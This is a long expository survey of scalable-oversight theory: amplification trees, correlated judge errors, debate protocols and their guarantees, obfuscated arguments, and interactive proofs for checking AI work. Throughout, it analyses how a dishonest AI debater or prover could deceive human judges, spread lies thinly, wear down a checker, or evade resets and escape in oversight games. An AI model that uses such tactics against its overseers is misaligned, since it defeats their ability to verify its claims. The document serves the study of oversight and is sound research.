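The harm from nine bad answers depends on how the judges combine subanswers. Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer, and the right answer at every leaf is yes. If each judge says yes only when all three subanswers are yes, one wrong leaf changes the root answer. If each judge follows the majority, leaf errors change the root answer only when at least two of the three subanswers are wrong at every level, which takes at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024, wrong leaves. Under either rule, a bad answer from the root judge still makes the result wrong.

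Corruption is more like the strict rule, because a judge who reads two harmless answers and one corrupting one may still be corrupted. If a single bad answer can spoil the output, a developer who wants a 99 per cent chance of success needs ε below about 1 in 9 million. To be 95 per cent confident of that from testing alone, the developer would need roughly 26 million test answers without a failure.

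### Outvoting a bad judge

Christiano wanted to use *reliability amplification*, which combines several copies of a judge who usually works well into a group that fails less often. Engineers do something similar with unreliable computers when they run a calculation several times and take the majority result. Christiano thought reliability amplification was necessary because ordinary amplification makes failure more likely. If an answer relies on ten decisions that each go wrong 1 per cent of the time, it goes wrong nearly 10 per cent of the time.

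With five copies of the judge at every point in the tree, a majority is bad only if at least three copies fail. If the copies fail independently, this happens with a probability of about 10ε³, or 1 in 100 billion, and the expected number of bad judgments across the whole tree falls from about nine to about one millionth. Using five copies takes five times as much labour.

Now suppose that a tenth of the failures are shared by all copies. On 1 question in 100,000, every copy gives a bad answer, and no vote among them can help:

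| Copies at each point | Expected bad results if failures are independent | Expected bad results if a tenth are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.0000009 | 0.9 |
| 101 | practically none | 0.9 |

If the copies all fail on the same questions, the tree has about a 59 per cent chance of containing at least one bad majority, however many copies vote. Voting among copies of one person therefore protects against random errors but not against *systematic errors*, which every copy makes on the same question.

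Real judges also write answers that are hard to count as votes, since five good summaries of the transit debate would all use different words. In Christiano's version, three copies discuss the question, each propose an answer, and then vote for the proposals they approve of. If one copy is bad and the group picks a proposal at random, it picks the bad one a third of the time, which is no better than using a single judge. To do better, the good copies have to recognise the bad proposal at least some of the time. If they can halve its chance of winning, the failure rate halves too. Nesting groups of three inside one another ten times might then cut failures a thousandfold, but would take 59,049 copies for each question.

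Christiano saw cases where discussion among the copies can't work. If a judge picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't tell which is bad, the failure rate stays at 1 per cent. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others may also sway the discussion. Discussion also risks spreading value corruption, because two more copies read what a corrupted copy writes.

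### Errors that every copy makes

An average failure rate hides large differences between questions. On a question that each copy gets wrong 60 per cent of the time, a vote of five is wrong 68 per cent of the time and a vote of 101 is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. As the number of votes from one model grows, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is its most common one, according to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026). If ρ is the correlation between any two votes, N votes are worth only

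N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, 100 votes are worth about nine, and no number of votes is worth more than ten. The variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) leads to the same limit.

Two puzzles show how much this matters in practice. For their million-step Towers of Hanoi run, Meyerson and colleagues kept asking for the next move until one answer was k votes ahead. If the right answer comes up with probability p and has a single rival, it wins with probability

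1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a lead of three votes, the chance of a mistake anywhere in the million steps is about 0.1 per cent. The lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. When the researchers tested 10,000 random steps twice, the model got no step wrong both times. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced these shared errors by throwing out responses that were very long or badly formatted, which tended to appear when the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

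Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, used similar voting on Checkers Jumping, in which a player swaps two blocks of pieces along a line. They told the model o4-mini the winning strategy and asked it for one move at a time. It succeeded in 76 per cent of runs with 11 pieces on each side, 16 per cent with 12 and none with 13, although the 13-piece puzzle takes only 195 moves. Most moves were easy, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. When the researchers also had it predict eight moves ahead wherever the votes disagreed, its success rate with 13 pieces rose to 76 per cent. This is a difficulty for schemes that keep judges safe by showing them as little as possible, because here the judge had to consider more than one move at a time to correct a systematic error.

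The hard moves differed between models, so a mixed group might do better than copies, but the evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement is expected by chance, because a multiple-choice question has few wrong options. But a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models with the same developer or architecture. Agreement between models may therefore become weaker evidence as the models improve.

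*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that errors may be more widely shared in research done by AI systems than in research done by humans, because the AI systems have the same weights, data and training. Training on human approval also tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. These are predictions rather than measurements, and the paper accepts that human researchers share biases too. Still, a tree of judges who all imitate one person is close to the worst case. Even if a developer imitated fifty different people, the imitations might share errors if the same underlying model produced them all.

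### A human who is wrong on unknown questions

Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute proposed in 2025 a way for debate to tolerate some systematic error. They treat human judgement as a *human oracle*, a function H: X → ΔY that maps each question in the set X to a probability distribution over the set of answers Y, so the same question may get different answers. M is a large computation that consults H, usually a tree with human answers at its leaves. The claim to prove is that M(H) is safe.

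That asks a great deal of M. It can average out random mistakes by asking again, but if H is systematically wrong about something, M has to find its way to the answer through other questions. Hilton and Irving therefore assume that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. So ε is now a share of questions, instead of the chance that any one answer goes wrong. Their protocol changes debate as follows:

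1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a rule R that marks certain questions as ones where the human's answer can't be trusted.
3. R may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
4. Whenever the debate consults the human on a marked question, Bob can replace the answer with anything he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds no matter which fraction ε of the questions contains errors. Nobody has to find the human's real mistakes, because Bob can do at least as much damage as those mistakes could.

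Suppose μ gives equal weight to all 59,049 leaf questions in the tree and ε is 1 in 10,000. Bob can then change five answers, enough to overturn a conclusion that requires every leaf answer to be yes, but far too few to overturn one that follows the majority at each step. The protocol is conservative, so Alice also loses when her conclusion is true but depends on a single answer.

Bob can't write down R, because it has to cover every possible question. Hilton and Irving suggest taking a snapshot of Bob before the debate and calling it Cliff. Anyone can ask Cliff whether to reject a question, and the system resets him after each reply, which keeps him consistent. Developers can sample questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff has to work out a strategy for the whole debate before it starts. Hilton and Irving thought it might be possible to build him up gradually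 instead, but weren't sure how, because different branches of the tree can ask overlapping questions.

The protocol would also help with some corrupted judges. If Bob has marked a question that corrupts its judge, he can replace the judge's answer, so a conclusion that still holds after all of Bob's changes doesn't depend on that judge. But this protects only the verdict, not the judge or the person who reads the output. The protocol also treats each answer as right or wrong, which is difficult for the tree's value judgements.

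### A fraction of which questions?

The assumption about ε means little until someone specifies μ. It might be the *natural* distribution of questions that people normally meet, or the *induced* distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge. The two can differ greatly. Suppose people are wrong on 1 in 10,000 of the questions they normally meet, mostly puzzles about compound interest over long periods. A debater who wins by exploiting this weakness could learn to steer half of all debates to questions that people get wrong. The judge would then be wrong in about half of all debates, even though the assumption would still be true for the natural distribution.

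Developers can observe the induced distribution by recording what trained debaters ask, but they may not know the natural one. In either case, they have to assume that the human is right on everything outside the fraction ε.

A broad distribution can also let Bob rewrite every answer relevant to a debate. A commenter on the proposal illustrated this with the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will ever stop. Questions relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of questions about all programs, so Bob could rewrite every answer that bears on it. Similarly, in a debate about the Elm Street tunnel, if fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the questions in μ concern the tunnel, Bob can mark them all, and Alice can't use anything the human says about it. Choosing a μ closer to the debate would prevent this, but ε would then cover fewer of the strange questions on which people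 are most likely to fail.

The commenter also asked how an experiment could measure ε when nobody has correct answers to compare with the human's. One reply was to give sample questions to larger teams with more time and expertise, which works only if μ is known. Another was to increase ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then reduce it a little. This second method would show how cautious the developer can be while the system still makes progress, but it wouldn't measure how often people are wrong.

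### Two questions about the full computation

Irving thinks of amplification and debate as fast ways to evaluate a computation that is too large to run. In principle, someone could follow every branch instead of letting the debaters choose one. He then divides the safety problem into two questions:

1. Are all perturbations of the full computation safe?
2. If we train for debate, do we get one of those?

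A perturbation is a version of the computation with some answers altered. For the tree of 88,573 judges, a safety argument has to show that the output is acceptable whichever nine or so answers go wrong, and that the trained system differs from the tree in no more answers than that. Whether the trained system stays within that limit depends partly on how faithfully a model imitates the judge.

Systematic bias can make the full computation unsafe before training begins. Irving gives the example of AI systems that do safety research, which many organisations plan to supervise with these methods. People tend to be optimistic about new safety schemes, and if every judge is slightly too optimistic, the full tree may approve a bad scheme. Perfect training would then reproduce the approval. The protocol with Bob relies on the debate instead of the computation to handle part of this problem, but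 only for biases that affect a small share of the questions.

### Checking a sample of the answers

A computation that tolerates some wrong answers is also easier to check. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) describe protocols in which a single AI system proves its result, so nobody has to assume that one of two debaters is honest. They call a computation *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the human's answers never changes its output. To claim a false output for such a computation, a system must misreport more than a fraction ε of the answers, so a random check has a good chance of finding a false one.

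In the majority tree where the correct answer at every leaf is yes, a system that claims the root's answer is no has to misreport at least 1,024 leaves, or 1.7 per cent of them. About 170 random checks would catch it 95 per cent of the time. In the strict tree, it needs to misreport only one leaf, and the checker would have to examine about 56,000 leaves to catch it as often. This is why no efficient protocol of this kind can exist for every computation. Chen and colleagues credit this result to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. Debate researchers have a related idea called a *stable* decomposition, in which small errors in the sub-answers do not overturn the main answer.

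The system must also prove that it combined the answers correctly. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the work this takes by returning the system to a saved state between questions, so that its reply to one can't depend on the others. The reset protects the person checking much as it protects a short-lived judge, and it fails for a similar reason if the system can keep notes where the reset doesn't reach. In their largest test, the computation consulted its oracle about 67 million times, while the checker needed only about 76 queries. The oracle was a simple program that recognises digits, so the test provides evidence about the amount of checking needed but not about how people would perform.

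Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by rephrasing its questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Asking several copies of the same judge would do little to reduce systematic error, and rephrasing helps only if the error depends on the wording. Their protocols also treat the human's answers as correct, so even if all 170 checks succeed, they establish only that the system reported the judge's answers honestly. The output is right only if the judge's errors stay within what the computation can tolerate.

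### Error rates for a single review

People also make mistakes when they carry out a check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person who questions an AI about a claim over several rounds. Each round has two bounds. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

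1 − c(1 − q).

Suppose q is 0.5 and c is 0.9. A false claim then passes each round with probability at most 0.55, so requiring eight passes in a row brings the chance of accepting it below 1 per cent. But in the model, a true claim is guaranteed to pass only if the person gets all eight checks right, and the chance of that is 43 per cent, even if the AI always answers well. Raising c to 0.99 cuts the number of rounds to seven and raises the chance of getting every check right to 93 per cent. So extra checks are useful only if the person rarely makes mistakes.

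Zhang and colleagues require c to hold after any conversation, whatever the AI has said, and don't assume that the rounds are independent. An average of 90 per cent on ordinary checks therefore isn't enough, because an AI that wears the judge down or changes what they care about could push c far lower in later rounds. Nobody has shown how to bound c against that kind of influence. The researchers' simulations used models in place of people, so they provide no estimate of it.

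In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated success rates for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. The process works only if every step does, so they multiplied the chances of success at each step. If each of ten steps had a 95 per cent chance of success, the whole process would succeed about 60 per cent of the time.

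They measured how well models of different strengths played four games against each other, then calculated the best number of steps for a gap of 400 Elo points between the first supervisor and the final system. Elo is a rating scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven.

| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7 per cent |
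| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5 per cent |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0 per cent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4 per cent |

Debate looks by far the safest, but its 51.7 per cent success rate is barely above the 50 per cent a judge would get by picking sides at random. The games are simple, and the researchers used models available in early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real system. Multiplying the success rates of the steps also assumes that the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues accept that links between them could make matters better or worse. If supervisors share a weakness, they tend to fail together, which raises the chance that no step fails but also means that a trick that works once may keep working.

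### Correct answers that share an assumption

All these calculations are about wrong answers, but a tree can also go wrong when every subanswer is as reliable as stated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each giving evidence that a new AI system has no hidden aims. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but if they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they can all be wrong at once, and someone who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

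In the transit tree, the judge in charge of costs might receive three estimates, each with an honest warning that it has a 10 per cent chance of being too low. The chance that all three are too low is 1 in 1,000 if they are independent, but 1 in 10 if they all depend on the same forecast of inflation. In weak HCH, the judge may never learn that the estimates share a forecast, but with pointers they could find out if they thought to ask.

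Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing schemes, including amplification and debate, have no good way to combine uncertain answers that are linked like this. The links can be hard to find because a group of results may depend on one another even when no two of them appear related. Relying on a few key papers would leave fewer links to miss, but we would have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies and scoring those studies by how well a second AI can use them to predict the original conclusions.

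## How debate traces a false claim to a step the judge can check

The inductive argument works up from the leaves. If every subanswer is sound, so is the answer that relies on them. Debate uses the same logic in reverse. If true subanswers always lead to a true answer, a false answer must rest on at least one false subanswer, which must rest on another, and so on down to a leaf. A judge can therefore expose a false claim about an enormous tree by checking one leaf, as long as someone leads them to the right one.

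Suppose Alice claims that the first transit design would cost 900 million over thirty years, when the true figure is 1,100 million. She has to divide her total among construction, vehicles and maintenance. Her three figures add up to 900 million, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob picks maintenance. She divides that figure among the tunnels, and Bob picks the one under Elm Street. A few steps later, she has to state what the city paid for one repair, and the judge looks at the invoice. If each question splits into ten subquestions, over nine levels, the tree has a billion leaves, but Bob makes only nine choices.

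This works only if each split is valid, someone picks out a false subclaim at every level, and the judge is right about the leaf. The theory largely assumes valid splits. Before they start, both debaters accept a simple rule for combining subanswers, such as "the claim is true if most of the subclaims are". This avoids one difficulty of the inductive argument, where a judge might draw a wrong conclusion from true subanswers. Most of the theoretical work since 2018 has been about how to find the false subclaim.

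### Completeness and soundness

Two terms describe what a debate protocol guarantees. Alice defends a claim and Bob disputes it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define them roughly as follows:

- *Completeness c:* if the claim is true, an honest Alice gets the judge to accept it with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- *Soundness s:* if the claim is false, an honest Bob keeps the probability that the judge accepts it to at most s, whatever Alice does.

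They require c to be above one half and s to be below it. Both conditions are needed because a judge could achieve perfect soundness by rejecting every claim, which would make it useless, or perfect completeness by accepting every claim, which would make it dangerous.

A modest gap between c and s is enough, because the developer can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. If c is 0.6 and s is 0.4, about 130 repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to 1 per cent. This assumes that errors are independent across repetitions, but copies of one judge often make the same errors.

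### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues illustrated the original protocol with the problem of counting primes. It is easy to check whether one number is prime but hard to count all the primes in a huge range. In a small version of their example, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. At each step she must give a count for each half of the disputed range, and the two counts have to add up to her previous one.

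| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

Alice must now defend the claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that 15 is 3 × 5. The judge only had to add small numbers and check one of them. Each extra step doubles the range a debate can cover, so 20 steps are enough for a million numbers.

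Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm H, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Suppose that Alice makes one statement x about a question q, Bob makes one reply y, and H then decides. Alice can win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is some statement x that satisfies the judge whatever Bob replies. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula, and lets the debate settle harder questions. If the number of statements can also grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in *PSPACE*. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially long to do so. They include perfect play in a version of Go with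 a limit on the number of turns.

To choose the right half each time, Bob has to know the true count for both halves, so he must be able to solve the whole problem himself. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues presented it as an analogy and didn't expect machine learning systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

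### Lies that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) described tests of the game with human judges and debaters. They found remedies for several tricks, such as a dishonest debater using an ambiguous term and choosing its meaning only after hearing the objection. But they had no remedy for an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument split into steps so that neither debater can feasibly find the faulty step.

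In the standard example, x is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. A quick calculation called the Miller–Rabin test can convince both debaters that x isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Nobody knows a fast way to find them, and RSA encryption depends on this difficulty. Alice nevertheless claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten statements is false, but not which one. When he picks a range, Alice divides it into ten again. Getting down to a single number takes about 300 rounds, and if Bob guesses each time, his chance of ending at the factor is 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

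The lie can still be traced in principle, because one of the ranges does contain a factor. But Bob can't tell which one, and Alice may not be able to either. The judge then has no good way to decide the debate. If Alice wins whenever Bob fails to find the mistake, she can win with false arguments. But if Bob can win by insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere, he can defeat true arguments too, since he could say the same about a number that really is prime.

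Barnes and Christiano thought this might be an important limit on amplification as well as debate. A judge in an amplification tree might ask about each of the ten ranges and get the answer "no factor found" every time. Each answer would be reasonable, but together they would naturally lead the judge to a false conclusion.

### Writing the whole argument down

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 scheme, avoids the problem by making Alice write out all T steps of her argument in a transcript. Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can read the transcript line by line, so he doesn't have to guess what lies further down an unwritten tree. Alice can't use the argument about factors, because the full version would need a line for each of about 10³⁰⁰ numbers.

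The name refers to limits on both the honest debater's work and the judge's. In the simplest version, where the human always gives the same answer to the same question, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T. The human answers a constant number of questions, however long the argument is. An honest debater with these limits wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

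This version relies on *cross-examination*, in which a debater or the judge questions separate copies of a debater that can't communicate. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had earlier introduced this to debate in *Writeup*. A copy that hasn't seen the rest of the exchange can't adjust its answer to escape the latest objection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can create such a copy by removing earlier messages from a model's context. The debaters are therefore reset much as a short-lived judge is, and for a similar reason.

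Human answers also vary from one occasion to the next, which gives a dishonest debater another opening. Irving and colleagues had noticed that if every step of a process involves chance, Alice can choose outcomes that each look plausible but together are wildly improbable. The 2023 scheme takes this choice away from her:

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that a human would answer yes.
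2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1.
3. They add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and count the answer as yes if the result is no higher than Alice's probability.
4. Bob can stop the debate at any step, and the judge then compares Alice's probability with how people actually answer.

Neither debater can steer the outcome as long as the other's number is random and unknown to them. In one of the paper's examples, Alice, an AI, reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study, claiming that three-quarters of people would say its method has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, human raters examine that study alone, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them see a clear flaw in its method.

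This scheme has a completeness of 3/5 and a soundness of 2/5, but the number of human answers it needs depends on how easily small errors add up. If shifting every human probability by at most δ can change the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, the number of answers needed grows with K². An argument that fails if any one of its 1,000 judgements fails can have a K of about 1,000, and then the scheme saves no human effort.

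The number of questions can be constant and still be large. With K equal to 1, the paper's formula requires about 20 million human answers to settle an objection, because the check has to detect an error of about 1 in 600 in Alice's probability. Proofs like this aren't designed to keep such numbers small, so a practical version might need far fewer answers, but the theorem alone doesn't show that collecting enough of them is feasible.

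Its main drawback is that Alice must be able to produce a complete argument that people could check in principle. For a large change to a computer program, she would have to document how and why every part works. A very capable system might also reach conclusions for which no such argument of reasonable length exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open how to handle a judge who is wrong on some questions, the problem Hilton and Irving later took up.

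### Making Alice find the mistake

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, goes back to splitting claims as the debate proceeds, and deals with obfuscation by changing who has to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a corrected version. Alice, the *prover*, splits claims, and Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely they are to be true.

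1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. Alice gains if these new probabilities imply a change in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
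4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
5. At a leaf, the human's answer takes the place of Bob's estimates.

In the argument about factors, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. He then gives each of Alice's ten statements a 90 per cent chance of being true, but gives no chance to her conclusion that all ten are true. These estimates are consistent, and Alice can gain from them only if she knows where the factor is. If she doesn't, she will probably choose a range where Bob is off by only a tenth. If she splits that range in the same way, he will be off by about a hundredth, so her reward stays tiny.

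This works against dishonest arguments, but a dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice. If x really is prime, he can still claim that one of the ten ranges probably contains a factor, and spread the error so thinly that she gains little by exposing any part of it. Alice therefore needs an argument that small errors can't overturn. A decomposition is *ρ-stable* if it meets the following condition for every ε:

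if each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main answer is wrong with probability at most ρε.

When a claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because ten separate errors, each with a 1 per cent chance, can overturn the claim 10 per cent of the time. When a claim needs only a majority of its subclaims and two-thirds support it, ρ is about 4, however many subclaims there are. The first version of the paper defined stability using the probability of a subclaim given the answers to others, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed the definition by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

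Completeness requires a stable decomposition and an Alice who can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up, but soundness requires neither. If Alice's argument is unstable or obfuscated, Bob can still keep her average reward low, so the protocol fails by rejecting some true claims rather than by accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that the protocol can't avoid this because it can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. They suggest reducing these rejections by having computers check mathematical proofs, which depend on every step, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

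The guarantee is also weaker than that of doubly-efficient debate because it holds only on average over a set of questions. The main result is that, in equilibrium, Alice answers at least a fraction 1 − 5ε of them correctly. If ε is 1 per cent, she could be wrong on up to 5 per cent of the questions, and those could be the ones that matter most.

The other weakness is the kind of equilibrium, a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. For any strategy she chooses, some Bob can hold her to the reward she deserves, but the right Bob may depend on her strategy. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but not that training would find him. It constructs him through a procedure that nobody could run, because the procedure has to consult the true answers. Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models on this game in *When Debate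 Fails*, and neither side learned to play it well, although Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the theory.

The bound on Bob's size grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims, because he has to give a probability to every combination of answers. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. For a claim that rests on 99 research papers, it has 90 digits, so Alice would have to group the papers into smaller questions first.

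### How thinly a lie can be spread

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the choice of subclaim back to Bob but doesn't require him to know which one is false. In its main example, Alice argues that most of the published papers on a subject support a claim. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support the claim. If fewer than a majority of 50 actually do, she must have misreported at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, and his chance of choosing a misreported paper is at least 17/66, or slightly more than 1 in 4.

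The same approach works for other combining rules if Bob chooses the probabilities carefully. To do so, he gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The *fractional block sensitivity* of the argument is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. In the example, any such set includes at least 17 of the 66 papers, so a weight of 1/17 for each paper is enough, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9.

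If Alice's conclusion is false and Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. This is because correcting all her false subanswers would change her conclusion, so their total weight is at least 1. Fractional block sensitivity is the same quantity as ρ in the definition of stability, so the two protocols can handle the same class of problems.

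The full protocol sets a limit on ρ in advance and repeats these steps at each level:

1. Alice splits the current claim and answers every subclaim. Her answers must imply the claim she is defending, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. If it exceeds ρ, she loses.
3. Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the weights, and the debate moves to it.
4. At a leaf, Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

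With d levels, a single run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose ρ is 4 and there are three levels, each splitting a claim into 99 parts. One run then has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and 293 runs are enough to catch it with 99 per cent probability. Each run needs only one human answer, so the human checks 293 leaves, about 0.03 per cent of the 99³ = 970,299 that a full search would have to examine.

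How much this saves depends on how close the vote is:

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest she must have misreported if it is false | Sensitivity | Chance of catching the lie in one run with three such levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 1 in 8 |
| 80 of 99 | 31 | 2.6 | 1 in 17 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 3.9 | 1 in 59 |
| 55 of 99 | 6 | 9.2 | 1 in 770 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |

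In the last row, a single misreported paper can reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. With a limit of 4, Alice loses as soon as she makes this argument, even if exactly 50 papers do support the claim. She can still win if she finds a more robust argument for the claim. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, because people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on many fuzzy judgements and would fail if one of them changed.

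But some important questions are close. The evidence about whether a tunnel is safe might be evenly balanced, even though one wrong answer would be much worse than the other. A city could instead ask whether the evidence leaves a serious chance of collapse, which may have a more stable answer. The protocol doesn't include a step for changing the question, so somebody has to notice that the answer to the original one wasn't stable enough.

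In the majority tree from the discussion of errors, two of a judge's three subanswers must be wrong to change the result, so the sensitivity is 3/2 at each level. Over ten levels, a run catches a false answer at the root with probability at least (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 58. A random check in the interactive proofs of Chen, Kalai and Xi has the same chance. Li and colleagues explain that the robustness condition in that work is a special case of theirs, in which every answer has the same weight. Debate has the advantage that Alice can split the question as she goes, whereas Chen, Kalai and Xi's method needs the whole computation laid out in advance.

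### Guarantees for every question

The new protocol's guarantees hold for each question, not just on average. An honest Alice wins every time if she can answer all her subclaims and has a low-sensitivity argument. If Alice's answer is false, Bob's rule gives him at least the stated chance of catching her, whatever her strategy. Li and colleagues therefore call honesty a *dominant strategy*, one that is best for a player whatever the other does. Bob's rule is also the same for every Alice, which should make it easier to learn than a response to one particular opponent.

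The four protocols make different demands:

| Protocol | What the debaters can do | What Alice's argument must be like | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Both have unlimited computing power | Validly split | Every question, with perfect play |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | The honest debater has limited power | Written out in full and checkable by people | Every question |
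| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Both have limited power, but Bob may need somewhat more than Alice | Stable, with subclaims she can answer | An average over questions |
| Sensitivity-based debate (2026) | The honest debater has limited power | Low in sensitivity, with subclaims she can answer | Every question, after enough runs |

All the versions depend on how reliable the judge is, and repeating the debate can make the judge's errors matter more. Suppose the judge misreads 1 per cent of leaf questions at random. Over the 293 runs in the earlier example, an honest Alice would lose at least once about 95 per cent of the time, so a single loss would no longer show that her claim was false. The developer would have to compare her loss rate with the rate expected from a dishonest Alice. Those rates could be as close as 1 per cent and about 2.5 per cent, and telling them apart would take many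 more runs.

### Why a better protocol needs more than answers

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at every point in a tree with d levels, and that the leaves all ask different questions. Then anyone who wants to reach the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε must consult the human oracle at least

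(1 − 2ε) ρᵈ

times. For the example with ρ equal to 4 and three levels, a 99 per cent success rate takes at least 63 consultations. The protocol's 293 is a few times higher, but both numbers grow with ρᵈ. The bound applies to each particular tree, so a protocol can't escape it by doing well on easier problems.

The proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker that can see the entire tree but can't ask about most of the leaves. There is always some set of leaves that the checker rarely asks about but that would change the root answer if reversed. If two humans disagree only about those leaves, the right verdict is different for each of them, but the checker gets the same answers from both unless it asks about one of those leaves. To tell the two humans apart reliably, it has to ask roughly ρᵈ questions.

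These consultations include Bob's own predictions of what the human would say, so the theorem limits how much work the debaters and judge together can save. It doesn't require a real person to answer ρᵈ questions. Bob could examine every leaf himself and show the person only one, as doubly-efficient debate would allow, but he would then have to do the work of a full search.

It also assumes that human judgement is a *black box*, meaning that the checker can ask questions and see the answers but can't use any knowledge of how the human produces them. Li and colleagues infer that improving on their protocol will require more than black-box access, at least for problems split up in this way. When a computation is fully specified, for example, a limited checker can verify any problem in PSPACE by questioning one untrusted prover, with no opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in the 2023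 paper that this result fails once the computation has to consult a black box.

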